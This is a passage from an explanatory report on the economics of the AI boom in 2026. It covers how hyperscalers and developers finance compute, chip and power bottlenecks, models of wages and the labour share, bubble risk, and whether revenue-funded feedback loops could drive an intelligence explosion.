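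The accounts for that quarter are roughly consistent with this. 王 reports that three of the companies spent more cash than they took in, including capital spending. The shortfall was about $33.5 billion at Amazon, $9.1 billion at Alphabet and $2.1 billion at Meta. Microsoft still had $18.6 billion left over, partly because suppliers delivered some of its computing capacity late. Alphabet and Meta ran short earlier than their own trends implied, though a $5.2 billion European fine accounted for more than half of Alphabet's shortfall. All four remained profitable, because companies spread the cost of a data centre over the years they expect to use it when they calculate profit.

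Borrowing and share sales fill the gap. The Bank of England's November report said the hyperscalers were on course to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Milliken and Seers's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. 世界新聞網's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫* adds that this was more than double the 2025 total and about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings. Alphabet also raised nearly $85 billion in the second quarter by selling new shares.

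Much of the finance doesn't appear as debt in the hyperscalers' accounts. Typically, a separate company borrows to build a data centre, and a hyperscaler promises to rent it for many years. The lenders rely on that promise, so the hyperscaler carries much of the risk. The Bank of England put the hyperscalers' total exposure, including such promises, at more than $4 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026).

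Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 was the largest stock-market debut on record. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, and raised another $26 billion in a private sale at the same price, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion including employees' share awards, or about 18 times its run-rate revenue, so investors were paying almost entirely for sales that Anthropic had yet to make. The $107.3 billion total would cover 12% of Anthropic's commitments, or about a year and a half of them at the first year's rate.

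It is unclear whether this money comes out of other investment. In July, the Bank of England saw little evidence that AI companies were making it harder for other businesses or governments to borrow. By November, it thought the sums might be large enough to push up real interest rates (rates after subtracting inflation) around the world, which would raise costs for governments, households and other firms. Rates rose in 2026 mainly because of the energy prices and inflation that followed the war in the Middle East, so it's hard to tell from borrowing costs alone whether AI investment also contributed.

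### Chips and memory

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that developers buy, took in $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Tom's Hardware reports that data-centre sales made up 93% of that revenue and that demand still exceeded what Nvidia could deliver. In another sign of the shortage, Epoch AI noted in May that the hourly rent for an AI chip had risen about 30% during the year.

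The AI boom spreads to Nvidia's suppliers through its purchase contracts. In six months, Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $279 billion and then to $390 billion. The latest rise came mainly from multi-year memory contracts. These commitments let memory makers build new plants with less risk, and Nvidia has offered to pay some suppliers in advance. Other buyers of memory, such as makers of phones and laptops, must compete for what remains.

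Nvidia honoured old prices for its customers while its own costs rose, so it expected its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to 71–72% in the following quarter. It planned to raise prices afterwards. A shortage of one part can therefore shift profit from one company in the chain to another, and then pass the cost to the final buyer, without increasing the number of chips made.

Leading developers can also gain compute by taking it from other users of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute used less than half. The rest served cloud customers, smaller developers and systems such as those that choose ads. If the two leaders' combined share began at 20% and rose by a third each year, it would reach about 80% within five years.

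The leading developers' current growth depends partly on a transfer they can make only once. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining fourfold annual growth would then require AI investment to more than double every year, starting from about $1 trillion, and concludes that this is possible only if AI has by then greatly sped up economic growth.

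### Electricity and people

AI computing uses tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much power as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 a year later, and the company expects more than 10 in 2027. Power companies need years to add that much generation and the lines to carry it. In its July report, the Bank of England listed electricity among the inputs that could limit how fast companies build.

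AI companies can outbid most other users of power because electricity is a small part of their costs. Anthropic and Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, has a capacity of 1.1 gigawatts and cost about $35 billion, or $7 billion a year spread over five years. At full power, it would use 9.6 million megawatt-hours a year, which would cost about $580 million at an illustrative price of $60 each. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the total annual cost by about 8%, but it could close an aluminium smelter, which spends a large part of its budget on power.

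Experienced AI researchers are scarcer still, since training one takes years. According to Epoch AI, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered top researchers enormous pay packages in 2025. Much of the pay is in shares. Anthropic expected to owe about $3.8 billion in tax on shares it was giving its staff, which would make the shares worth about $9.5 billion if the tax rate were 40%. Because the number of experienced researchers grows slowly, such offers mostly move them between companies and from universities to industry. Over a longer period, the offers also attract students and engineers from other fields, and AI may do more of the work itself.

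### Models of how much to invest

Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025) at Epoch AI built *GATE*, an economic model, partly to answer questions such as whether investing $1 trillion a year in AI is too much or too little. GATE has three linked parts. In the first, more training compute and better algorithms let AI do a larger share of the tasks in the economy. In the second, chips running the trained AI replace people at those tasks. The third is a standard growth model, in which output depends on labour, capital and research, and building too fast raises costs.

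An imaginary planner then divides each year's output between consumption and investment in chips, AI research and ordinary capital. The planner chooses the split that gives people the greatest total well-being from consumption, counting later years somewhat less. With Epoch AI's default settings, the planner starts by investing trillions of dollars a year in AI, many times what companies spent in 2025.

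This result follows from how much the world pays workers, which is roughly half of its $100 trillion of yearly output. If extra investment let AI do a fifth of their work one year sooner, the gain could approach $10 trillion, minus the cost of the chips used. Spending several trillion dollars to gain that year would be worthwhile.

A company would invest less than the planner even if it agreed about the technology, because competition may force it to pass most of the $10 trillion on to its customers. It also has to be able to survive a mistake, as Amodei's caution about buying compute showed. Investors who demand a high return for the risk will invest much less than the planner's optimum.

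The result also depends on numbers that nobody has measured, above all how much compute it would take to automate all work. If the true figure is a hundred times higher than the model's, the same trillions would buy far less automation. Physical work is a further difficulty because it needs robots as well as chips. GATE also counts only total consumption, so a path that leaves most people without income can score as well as one that shares the gains. It leaves out the risk that people lose control of AI. GATE is best read as a calculation of how valuable full automation would be if it worked, and that value helps explain why investors tolerate losses.

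People may also invest because they fear being left out. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that when AI takes over work, the income that workers used to earn goes to whoever controls the AI, and that richer households control more of the AI. Every household then wants to own more before that happens. Their efforts partly cancel out because each household's share is what matters, and they can't all increase their shares at once.

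In Maresca's model, this race raises interest rates long before the AI exists. Suppose a $100 machine earns its owner $3 a year and gives a claim on future AI labour worth $8 a year. Someone who lends $100 gets no such claim, so they will ask for about $11 a year in interest. Maresca's main calculations give interest rates of 10–16% on one-year loans, compared with about 3% without the race.

The governments of rich countries paid far less than that in late 2026. Savers may not expect such AI soon, or may doubt that wealth would decide who controls it, since governments could tax or redistribute the gains. Households can also buy shares in AI companies, and the race would then raise share prices more than interest rates. High share prices are consistent with that, but investors would also pay them if they simply expected large profits.

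### Wages when machines can do more of the work

Wages can rise or fall depending on whether investment in chips keeps pace with what AI can do. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) describes a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. Automation makes workers more productive at the tasks that remain, but it also sends people from automated tasks to compete for that work. Adding more machines makes workers scarce again, which raises wages.

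In an extreme case that shows both effects, 100 workers produce a good that needs equal amounts of every task. Each worker or machine (chips count as machines) does one unit of work a day. Workers can do any task, but machines can do only the automated ones. Output is the smaller of K + L and L / (1 − a), where K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers and a is the automated share of tasks. The first limit applies when every worker and machine is busy, and the second when there are too few workers for the tasks that only they can do.

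| Automated share of tasks | Machines | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100 | 143 | 1.43 | 100% |
| 49% | 100 | 196 | 1.96 | 100% |
| 60% | 100 | 200 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 60% | 160 | 250 | 2.50 | 100% |
| 100% | 160 | 260 | 1.00 | 38% |
| 100% | 900 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 10% |

Wages rise as automation goes from 30% to 49%, then halve at 60%, because 100 machines can't do all the automated work and people must compete with them for it. Adding 60 machines raises wages to 2.50. In three of the rows, workers receive all the income only because some machines stand idle and earn nothing, which would be less clear-cut in a real economy. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can keep rising forever if there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, because some work always remains for people, but wages collapse if AI eventually does every task.

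Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies what happens after AI can do everything, and separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from accessory work that growth doesn't depend on, such as some kinds of care or entertainment. Companies automate all bottleneck work, while people may keep some accessory work. A person's wage then tends toward the value of the compute needed to do the same job. If the chips needed for an hour of accounting could earn $10 doing something else, nobody will pay an accountant more than about $10 an hour.

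In Restrepo's analysis, workers' share of income falls toward zero as compute grows. Wages need not fall with it: in the last two rows of the table, the wage stays at 1.00 while output almost quadruples and workers' share drops from 38% to 10%. Whether people could live well on such a wage depends on its level, which could be above or below what they earned before, and on how much of the income from the machines they receive.

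### The 49.6% figure

Pay and benefits for American employees made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to the International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). That put 2026 on course to be the first year with a share below half since records began in 1929. The figure fits the models' prediction that automation lowers workers' share of income, but the share can also fall for other reasons.

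The boom in chips is one way the labour share could fall without any company replacing a worker. Nvidia's operating profit was $77.5 billion in its latest quarter, up from $36 billion a year earlier, according to ANI's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026). That increase is about $166 billion a year, or 0.5% of American income. If all of it counted as American income and nothing else changed, it would lower the labour share by about a quarter of a percentage point, which is more than half the gap between 50% and 49.6%.

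Expensive oil can also lower the labour share by raising profits at American energy companies. Gross income includes depreciation, the yearly loss in value of buildings and equipment, so an economy with more short-lived chips can show a lower share even if pay and profits after depreciation don't change. The share has also drifted down for decades, so some record lows are likely without a new cause. Before blaming automation, an economist would want to see the share fall more in industries and occupations where companies use AI heavily than in similar ones where they don't.

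### Who gains

In the autumn of 2026, companies near the start of the supply chain kept the most profit from each dollar of sales.

| Company or division, latest quarter | Revenue | Operating profit | Profit per $100 of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion | $67 |
| Amazon's cloud business | $46.0 billion | $17.8 billion | $39 |
| Google's cloud business | $30.7 billion | $11.1 billion | $36 |
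| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | −$3 |

The cloud divisions also sell services unrelated to AI, so the AI business on its own might differ more than the table shows. Their profits do not yet reflect most of the cost of data centres still under construction. Anthropic's small loss includes the cost of research meant to increase later earnings. Its owners have gained far more from the company's rising value than from its profits.

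Scarcity explains most of the ranking. Few companies can make the best chips, but a customer who dislikes one developer's model can switch to another. The ranking could change if chip production catches up, if Google and Amazon sell more of their own chips, or if one developer gets so far ahead that customers have no substitute. Customers gain when competition lowers the price of AI, but they gain less during a shortage, when developers ration access.

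Workers' gains depend on their jobs and what they own. An electrician or memory engineer benefits from the building boom now, and a worker whose pension holds shares benefits from high share prices. AI companies made up about half the value of the S&P 500 index of large American companies by June 2026, up from around a quarter in 2022, and the index makes up about half the value of the world's stock markets. A person with no savings whose job AI can do benefits from neither the building boom nor high share prices.

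### From wealth to political power

A few companies already hold the resources that matter most. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies can spend money on lobbying and election campaigns, as rich industries have long done. AI also gives them two less familiar ways to gain influence.

Government finances may come to depend on the AI boom. In July, the Bank of England noted that investors expected AI-driven growth to help governments carry their debts, and warned that a change in those expectations could unsettle the government bond market. This dependence would give finance ministers a reason to avoid rules that would frighten AI investors, even if no company lobbies against them.

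The owners of AI could also gain influence if AI replaced workers. Governments need workers to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, and workers can strike. If AI did most of that work, the state would need workers less, and strikes would do employers little harm. The owners of AI would supply more of the tax revenue and labour, giving them influence that voters might find hard to match. This would require AI far more capable and widespread than today's, and before then governments could tax AI companies or give citizens shares in them.

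Wealth doesn't automatically bring control, either. The companies compete, and their owners disagree about regulation. Much of the wealth is also the market value of shares, which can fall quickly. The companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week of November 2026, before recovering some of it. A government can tax, regulate or break up a company worth a trillion dollars unless it depends on that company for something it can't replace.

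### Whether it is a bubble

Sceptics argue that the money reflects a bubble, in which investors pay high prices mainly because prices have been rising, and that the money will vanish before AI does much more. The Bank of England's report of 26 November 2026 partly supports them. According to Milliken and Seers, the Bank called share prices "stretched" even after recent falls and said they depended heavily on AI companies delivering the profits investors expect. It also said the financing was increasingly "complex, circular and opaque", so trouble in one place could spread to others.

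Circular financing is when a supplier funds its own customers. Nvidia held stakes worth $109.7 billion in other companies in October 2026, many of which buy its chips or rent computers that contain them. It had also promised up to $105 billion of credit support for a data centre campus in Ohio that OpenAI will rent for 20 years. AMD, Broadcom and Google, which sell or design AI chips, were among the investors expected to buy the $26 billion of Anthropic shares in the private sale. If demand for AI fell, these suppliers could lose sales and the value of their investments at the same time.

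Circular financing is still too small to explain most of the demand. Nvidia's stakes, built up over years and increased by rising share prices, are worth about as much as its data-centre sales in a single quarter. Outside customers also pay for much of the AI in use, and Microsoft reported $677 billion of signed contracts for future services, 73% more than a year earlier. Contracts are better evidence of demand than share prices, though some come from AI developers that will need money from new investors to pay what they have promised.

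Anthropic, as a buyer of computing capacity, warns of the same weakness in its prospectus. Some of its suppliers borrow to buy chips, and if lenders withdraw, the capacity it has ordered "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). A developer could therefore lose compute because of a supplier's debts, even while its own sales were growing.

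Even if AI investment is a bubble, it still moves resources toward AI, because companies build data centres with investors' money whether or not the investors turn out to be right. A bubble would undermine the argument that heavy investment shows human-level AI is near, because investors' hopes are weak evidence about a technology that nobody has built yet. An overpriced company can also have a useful product. Many internet companies failed after 2000, but people went on to use the internet far more than before.

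In July, the Bank of England estimated the damage if investors lost faith in AI's profits. In its scenario, American share prices fall 45% over six quarters, and the interest companies pay above safe rates rises by 3.5 percentage points. British output falls by 2.2%, mostly because borrowing becomes expensive and shares lose value. British banks had already passed stress tests with worse conditions, but the Bank's confidence in them was based on the debts of mid-2026, and it warned that AI borrowing was growing quickly.

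After a crash, the physical assets would stay useful for different lengths of time. Power lines and data-centre buildings could serve for decades, unless new chips needed cooling or electricity that the old buildings couldn't supply. Chips lose value much faster. At the historical rate of improvement, $46 would buy the same computing power that cost $100 three years earlier. Much of the debt on data centres runs for more than ten years, so lenders could still be owed money long after the equipment inside had become obsolete.

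Owners would keep most of their existing chips running, since electricity costs little compared with the chips themselves, and rents would fall until customers used the spare capacity. Epoch AI points out that even if AI investment stopped growing, the world's stock of compute would keep growing for years. Developers that had promised to pay high prices far into the future would be hurt most. Stronger rivals, such as Google with its advertising income, could rent or buy the abandoned equipment cheaply and hire the staff, which would concentrate the world's compute in fewer companies.

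## How revenue from AI pays for better AI

A developer that spends its revenue on chips gets better AI only if the chips, and the research run on them, add to capability. Technology has helped improve itself before. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* gives the example of computer chips, which power the tools engineers use to design better chips. AI can also do some of the research on its successor and earn the money that pays for the rest. Whether progress then speeds up, or slows as improvements get harder to find, depends on how much AI contributes to research and revenue, and how much those in turn improve AI.

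### The research loop

Cunningham and colleagues start from algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. If a developer can match last year's model with half the compute, its algorithms are twice as efficient. By one measure, the compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026.

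Each discovery gives researchers something to build on, but it also uses up one of the easier improvements. Economists have found that steady progress takes more and more researchers in industries from farming to semiconductors. Suppose, for illustration, that a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency makes researchers find improvements 0.5% faster. When efficiency doubles, they find improvements 1.41 times as fast (2^0.5), but they would have to find them twice as fast to keep efficiency growing by the same percentage each year. Growth therefore slows unless the developer adds researchers.

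When AI does research, better algorithms also make the next model more capable, and a more capable model finds better algorithms faster. Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency raises capability by 0.75%, and a 1% rise in capability speeds up discovery by 0.4%. The product of these two elasticities is 0.3, which raises the total elasticity from 0.5 to 0.8. Each doubling of efficiency now makes discovery 1.74 times as fast, so growth still slows, but more gradually.

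If the total exceeds 1, each doubling of efficiency more than doubles the speed of discovery, and progress accelerates even if the developer adds no people or chips. This is self-sustaining acceleration. Even if AI did all the research, progress could slow if each improvement was much harder to find than the last. An intelligence explosion is therefore not certain, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably set one off.

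Crossing the threshold doesn't guarantee a fast takeoff either. If algorithms start by tripling in efficiency every year, the pace of improvement takes about four and a half years to double with a total elasticity of 1.1, and 11 months with 1.5.

### Adding customers

Revenue pays for more compute, which developers use for training, experiments and inference. Customers' use of AI also produces training data. Cunningham and colleagues need six elasticities to include these effects. The values below are invented.

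| Symbol | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| s | Effect of existing algorithms on the speed of discovery | 0.5 |
| p | Effect of capability on the speed of discovery | 0.4 |
| q | Effect of better algorithms on capability | 0.75 |
| m | Effect of training compute and data, added together, on capability | 0.5 |
| n | Effect of compute for experiments and inference, added together, on the speed of discovery | 0.8 |
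| v | Effect of capability on revenue | 0.2 or 0.3 |

Progress sustains its own acceleration when

pq / (1 − s) + vm + vqn / (1 − s) > 1

The expression pq / (1 − s) represents the research loop. Dividing by 1 − s accounts for the help that each discovery gives to later ones. The expression exceeds 1 exactly when s + pq exceeds 1, which is the earlier condition.

A more capable model earns more revenue, the developer spends it on training compute and data, and these make the next model more capable. This training loop needs no new algorithms.

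In the experiment loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI earns more revenue, and that revenue buys chips. The chips run experiments and AI researchers, which find better algorithms. The expression for this loop is vqn / (1 − s).

The formula assumes that 1% more revenue buys 1% more new compute and data. It also assumes that s and vm are each below 1, because either one at 1 or above would be enough for acceleration without the other loops.

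| v | Research loop | Training loop | Experiment loop | Sum | Pace of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | Halves in about 5 years |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.94 | Halves in about 58 years |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 1.11 | Doubles in about 15 years |

In this example, acceleration from research alone would eventually stop, but revenue from sales can make it self-sustaining. The threshold is a v of about 0.24, at which doubling capability raises revenue by about 18%.

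The last column assumes that algorithms triple in efficiency in the first year and that compute initially grows at the rate the equations imply (zero, 22% and 29% a year). After five years, the pace of progress is 8% lower than at the start when the sum is 0.94 and 20% higher when it is 1.11. Without a sales loop, it has more than halved. Revenue can therefore make a large difference to progress even when the sum is below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

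The assumption that compute grows in line with revenue is generous, because chip prices rise when every developer wants more chips. If 1% more revenue bought only 0.5% more new compute and data, the sum in the bottom row would fall from 1.11 to 0.86.

The condition comes from a more general theory in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which treats the economy as a network in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, if the rate of discovery in software and in chip design each had an elasticity of 0.7 to the field's own progress and 0.4 to the other's (invented figures), their growth would accelerate only through their combined effect. When both fields double, each makes discoveries 2.14 times as fast (2^1.1).

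Davidson and colleagues find that growth becomes explosive when the technological feedback loops between sectors and the economic feedback loop through output are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, they assume that AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors. Simulated output becomes infinite within six years, though in practice something the equations leave out would stop it first. The simulation starts from fully automated software research, whereas AI so far speeds up progress at Anthropic by perhaps 1.7 times.

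### What the measurements show

Cunningham and colleagues have roughly quantified the research loop, but not yet the loops through sales. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Doubling either training compute or algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Because algorithmic efficiency has been tripling each year while research inputs also roughly tripled, Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling research effort eventually doubles efficiency. For progress to sustain itself, each 4.5-point gain must therefore double research effort, which means raising it by roughly 15% per point.

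The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up programmers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. That works out to about 9% a point, compounded, and Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high.

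They also think the gain per point is rising, which an average over all 16 points would not show. If productivity rose by half over the first eight points and reached four times its starting level after all 16, the gain over the last eight would average 13% a point.

The 15% threshold is no more certain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress is tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But research inputs may also be growing more than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total inputs grew fivefold a year and algorithms improved only threefold, the threshold would be about 23%.

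*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reaches a similarly uncertain conclusion by a different method. Tadepalli, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, objects to models that measure all research labour on one scale, because they imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than a famous researcher. He separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work a chip does on those tasks. In a similar framework that Jones (2025) applies to any field, from cancer treatment to software design, AI's effect on research depends on the share of tasks it performs, its productivity at them and the strength of bottlenecks.

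In Tadepalli's model, AI's abilities and the supply of chips both have to improve fast enough. If AI could do nine-tenths of research tasks and chips were unlimited, the people doing the remaining tenth would limit research output to about 370 times what people could produce alone. But if the developer had only enough chips to run ten times as many AI researchers as it has people, output couldn't exceed 11 times what people could produce alone, however many tasks AI could do.

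Tadepalli estimates how fast the share of automated tasks is growing from METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task (in human working time) that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. He also combines four estimates of how fast AI is becoming more efficient, based mainly on the falling cost of running models at a fixed test score. By his estimate, each doubling of cumulative research has made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed for acceleration.

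With compute and human researchers held fixed, self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's 200,000 simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of such acceleration, because he chose the range of inputs to span the published estimates. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together.

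His model leaves out sales, experiments, which may hold research back, and AI with better research judgement than any person, which may speed it up. In another 37% of simulations, AI took over tasks fast enough but efficiency grew too slowly for research to accelerate. Acceleration requires growth in the total work that AI researchers can do, and both greater efficiency and more chips raise that total. Research in some of those simulations would therefore accelerate if revenue paid for chips fast enough. In the remaining 14%, too many tasks still needed people, and extra chips would not have helped.

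### A strong loop for one company, a weak one for the world

In the sales loops, "output" can mean either one developer's revenue or the output of the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues allow for both.

For a single developer, the training loop could already be strong. By their figures, the loop would sustain acceleration by itself if each one-point gain in capability raised the money available for training by about 15%. Anthropic's run-rate revenue grew from roughly $1.4 billion in February 2025 to $65 billion at the end of July 2026. If its models improved by about 16 points over that time and the improvement caused all the growth, each point raised revenue by about 27%.

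That figure is too high, because many customers were adopting AI that already existed, and some came from rivals, which slowed the rivals' progress. Anthropic's compute spending has also grown only about fourfold a year, much more slowly than its revenue. Still, the calculation shows that the training loop could plausibly matter as much as the research loop, so a calibration that omits the training loop can't rule out acceleration.

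Cunningham and colleagues note that developers' budgets depend more on what investors expect than on current revenue. In the equations, v should therefore measure how much extra money a better model brings in from customers and investors together. Investors speed up the loop when they are optimistic and can stop it when they aren't, even if the AI keeps improving.

The loop is far weaker for the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine-tenths of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise output by 0.8% over the next three. If capability rose by 30 points in that time, each point would add less than 0.03% to output. A developer can grow much faster than that by taking chips and workers from others, but only until few are left to take.

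The wider loop would strengthen if AI could also build things. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews economists' models of full automation and finds that automating production would dramatically raise growth under a wide range of assumptions, whereas automating research alone might not. If machines can do all the work of making machines, their number grows in proportion to how many already exist, and the supply of human workers no longer limits it. If each machine also becomes better at building others, their number might double in one year and triple in the next.

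AI that works only on computers can't do this, since people still build chip factories and power lines. Even when machines can build them, land and other natural resources may limit growth. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if these fixed resources earned 5% of income, roughly their share today, full automation would still raise the long-run growth rate more than tenfold.

### Why chips arrive too late for a fast takeoff

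Most of these equations treat feedback as continuous, but each round of a feedback loop takes time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of a round the generation time. An AI can take seconds to rewrite the software that runs it, while designing a better training process takes months and developing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades.

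Ord uses an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI does all the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, AI researchers then work twice as fast and finish the next in one year, the next in six months, and so on. Speed would become infinite after four years. But if no doubling could take less than six months, speed would have doubled only four times after four years, and would then grow fourfold a year.

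This limit applies however much each round improves the AI. Ord proves that capability can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough, which he considers highly unlikely. He suggests that AI progress might accelerate for a while, settle at a much faster but steady growth rate, and finally level off. Acceleration of this kind could still be dangerous, because an AI doesn't need infinite capability to far exceed people.

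One cycle of the sales loop takes two years or more if it requires a new data centre, because a developer has to release a model, win customers, collect their money, order chips and wait for the data centre to be built. Cunningham and colleagues left the sales loops out of their calibration partly because larger economic loops are slower, and Tadepalli held compute fixed for the same reason. If AI went from human level to superintelligence in six months, the revenue it earned in that time could not pay for a new data centre soon enough to contribute.

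A developer can shorten the wait by renting chips that someone else has already installed, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1. Investors can also pay for data centres before revenue from customers arrives. But the chips must exist before the takeoff, and investors must have expected the revenue early enough to build for it. Sales of weaker AI could therefore affect a short takeoff more than sales of human-level AI, because there would have been time to spend the earlier revenue on data centres.

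Even after the chips arrive, a year of higher spending raises a developer's stock of chips by a smaller percentage than it raises that year's purchases. Suppose a developer has $100 billion worth of chips and would normally add another $50 billion this year. If higher revenue lets it add $75 billion instead, its purchases are 50% higher, but its stock at the end of the year is only 17% higher, at $175 billion instead of $150 billion.

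Companies with enough money for chips may also have nowhere to put them. Cunningham and colleagues cite The Economist's report that local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Evidence on algorithms suggests that this wait matters, because some improvements work only in large training runs. A team led by Hans Gundlach retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. According to Tadepalli, all but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depended on scale.

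Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with an equation in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. If compute is 10 and algorithm quality is 30, capability is 100. Doubling algorithm quality leaves capability at 100, while doubling compute raises it to 400. Under this equation, even a large number of AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would soon stop making progress, and only more compute, which sales could pay for, would restart it.

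But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because developers kept giving them more compute. If developers stopped getting new chips, researchers would have reason to look for methods that work well at a fixed scale, as university researchers already do. Nobody knows how many such methods remain to be found.

### Better research without broader skill

The research loop depends on AI getting better at AI research, while the sales loops depend on it getting better at work that customers pay for. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow and broad capability, and show that progress in narrow capability could accelerate without progress in broad capability doing the same. A developer might train models more cheaply and do better on benchmarks each month while its AI remained mediocre at running a hospital ward or negotiating a contract.

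Whether narrow progress carries over to broad capability depends on how much each gain in algorithmic efficiency adds to it, and whether that amount shrinks over time. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency adds 10% to broad capability, the second 5% and the third 2.5%. If the gains kept halving, broad capability would level off about 21% above where it started, however fast the doublings came.

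Acceleration in AI research could also stall because AI may be good at improving only some parts of training. If half of the compute goes to a process that AI can't improve, making the other half ten times as efficient cuts the total compute needed by only 45%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect progress to come in spurts, each ending when the parts AI can't improve use most of the compute.

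An experiment by METR suggests that AI can run out of easy improvements quickly. METR gave an AI agent increasing sums to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agent found improvements cheaply at first, but its gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars. People's returns fell much more slowly, and each 1% speed-up they found cost an estimated $2,500. The agent's result comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence about newer models. But if the same pattern holds for research in general, a developer gains little by using its revenue to run more AI researchers.

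Ord adds that a measure of AI progress can rise without limit while important abilities are missing. An AI with an infinite METR time horizon could do the kinds of computer tasks METR tests with perfect reliability, but might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples. Much recent progress has relied on training AI on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and unlimited compute might not help much with work that a computer can't check.

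Narrow and broad capability overlap, most of all in programming. A narrow acceleration would therefore still raise sales of coding tools, and probably of AI for mathematics, chip design and other work that computers can check. The loop in which revenue pays for better AI would weaken once developers had sold to most of those customers. Revenue could then keep rising quickly only if AI improved at work that is harder to check, or if programmers found much more software worth writing.

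### Whether AI has to learn from use

Apart from the revenue it brings in, selling AI might be necessary because real-world use gives AI practice it needs to improve. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research will not quickly lead to superintelligence, because AI gets good only at what it can practise and most kinds of practice require real-world use. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. On this view, an AI that improved itself in isolation would get better at tests without getting better at the work the tests are meant to measure.

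Reed's argument starts with AI's training data. Programmers have left a public record of their code, so a model can learn to program by learning to predict that code. For most other jobs, the internet has descriptions and advice but few records of the work being done. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games, which can produce a model that writes well about chess but plays it badly.

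Reed argues that even if AI learns to get more from less data, as people do, this won't help when the relevant data do not exist. He doubts, for example, that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. He also argues that AI has improved largely because of better data, and less because of algorithms that learn more from the same amount.

A developer might instead have its AI practice in simulations. Reed objects that AI researchers can't tell whether a simulation is accurate without comparing it with the real world. He notes that human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on a well-known programming test, and programming is unusually easy to check. Some facts also don't exist until people act, such as exactly what customers will pay for a new product.

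If Reed is right, a developer that kept its best AI for research would save chips but lose the practice its next model needs, and no amount of research could make up for that. Serving customers would also take less away from research than its share of compute suggests, because the same chips would earn money and collect training data.

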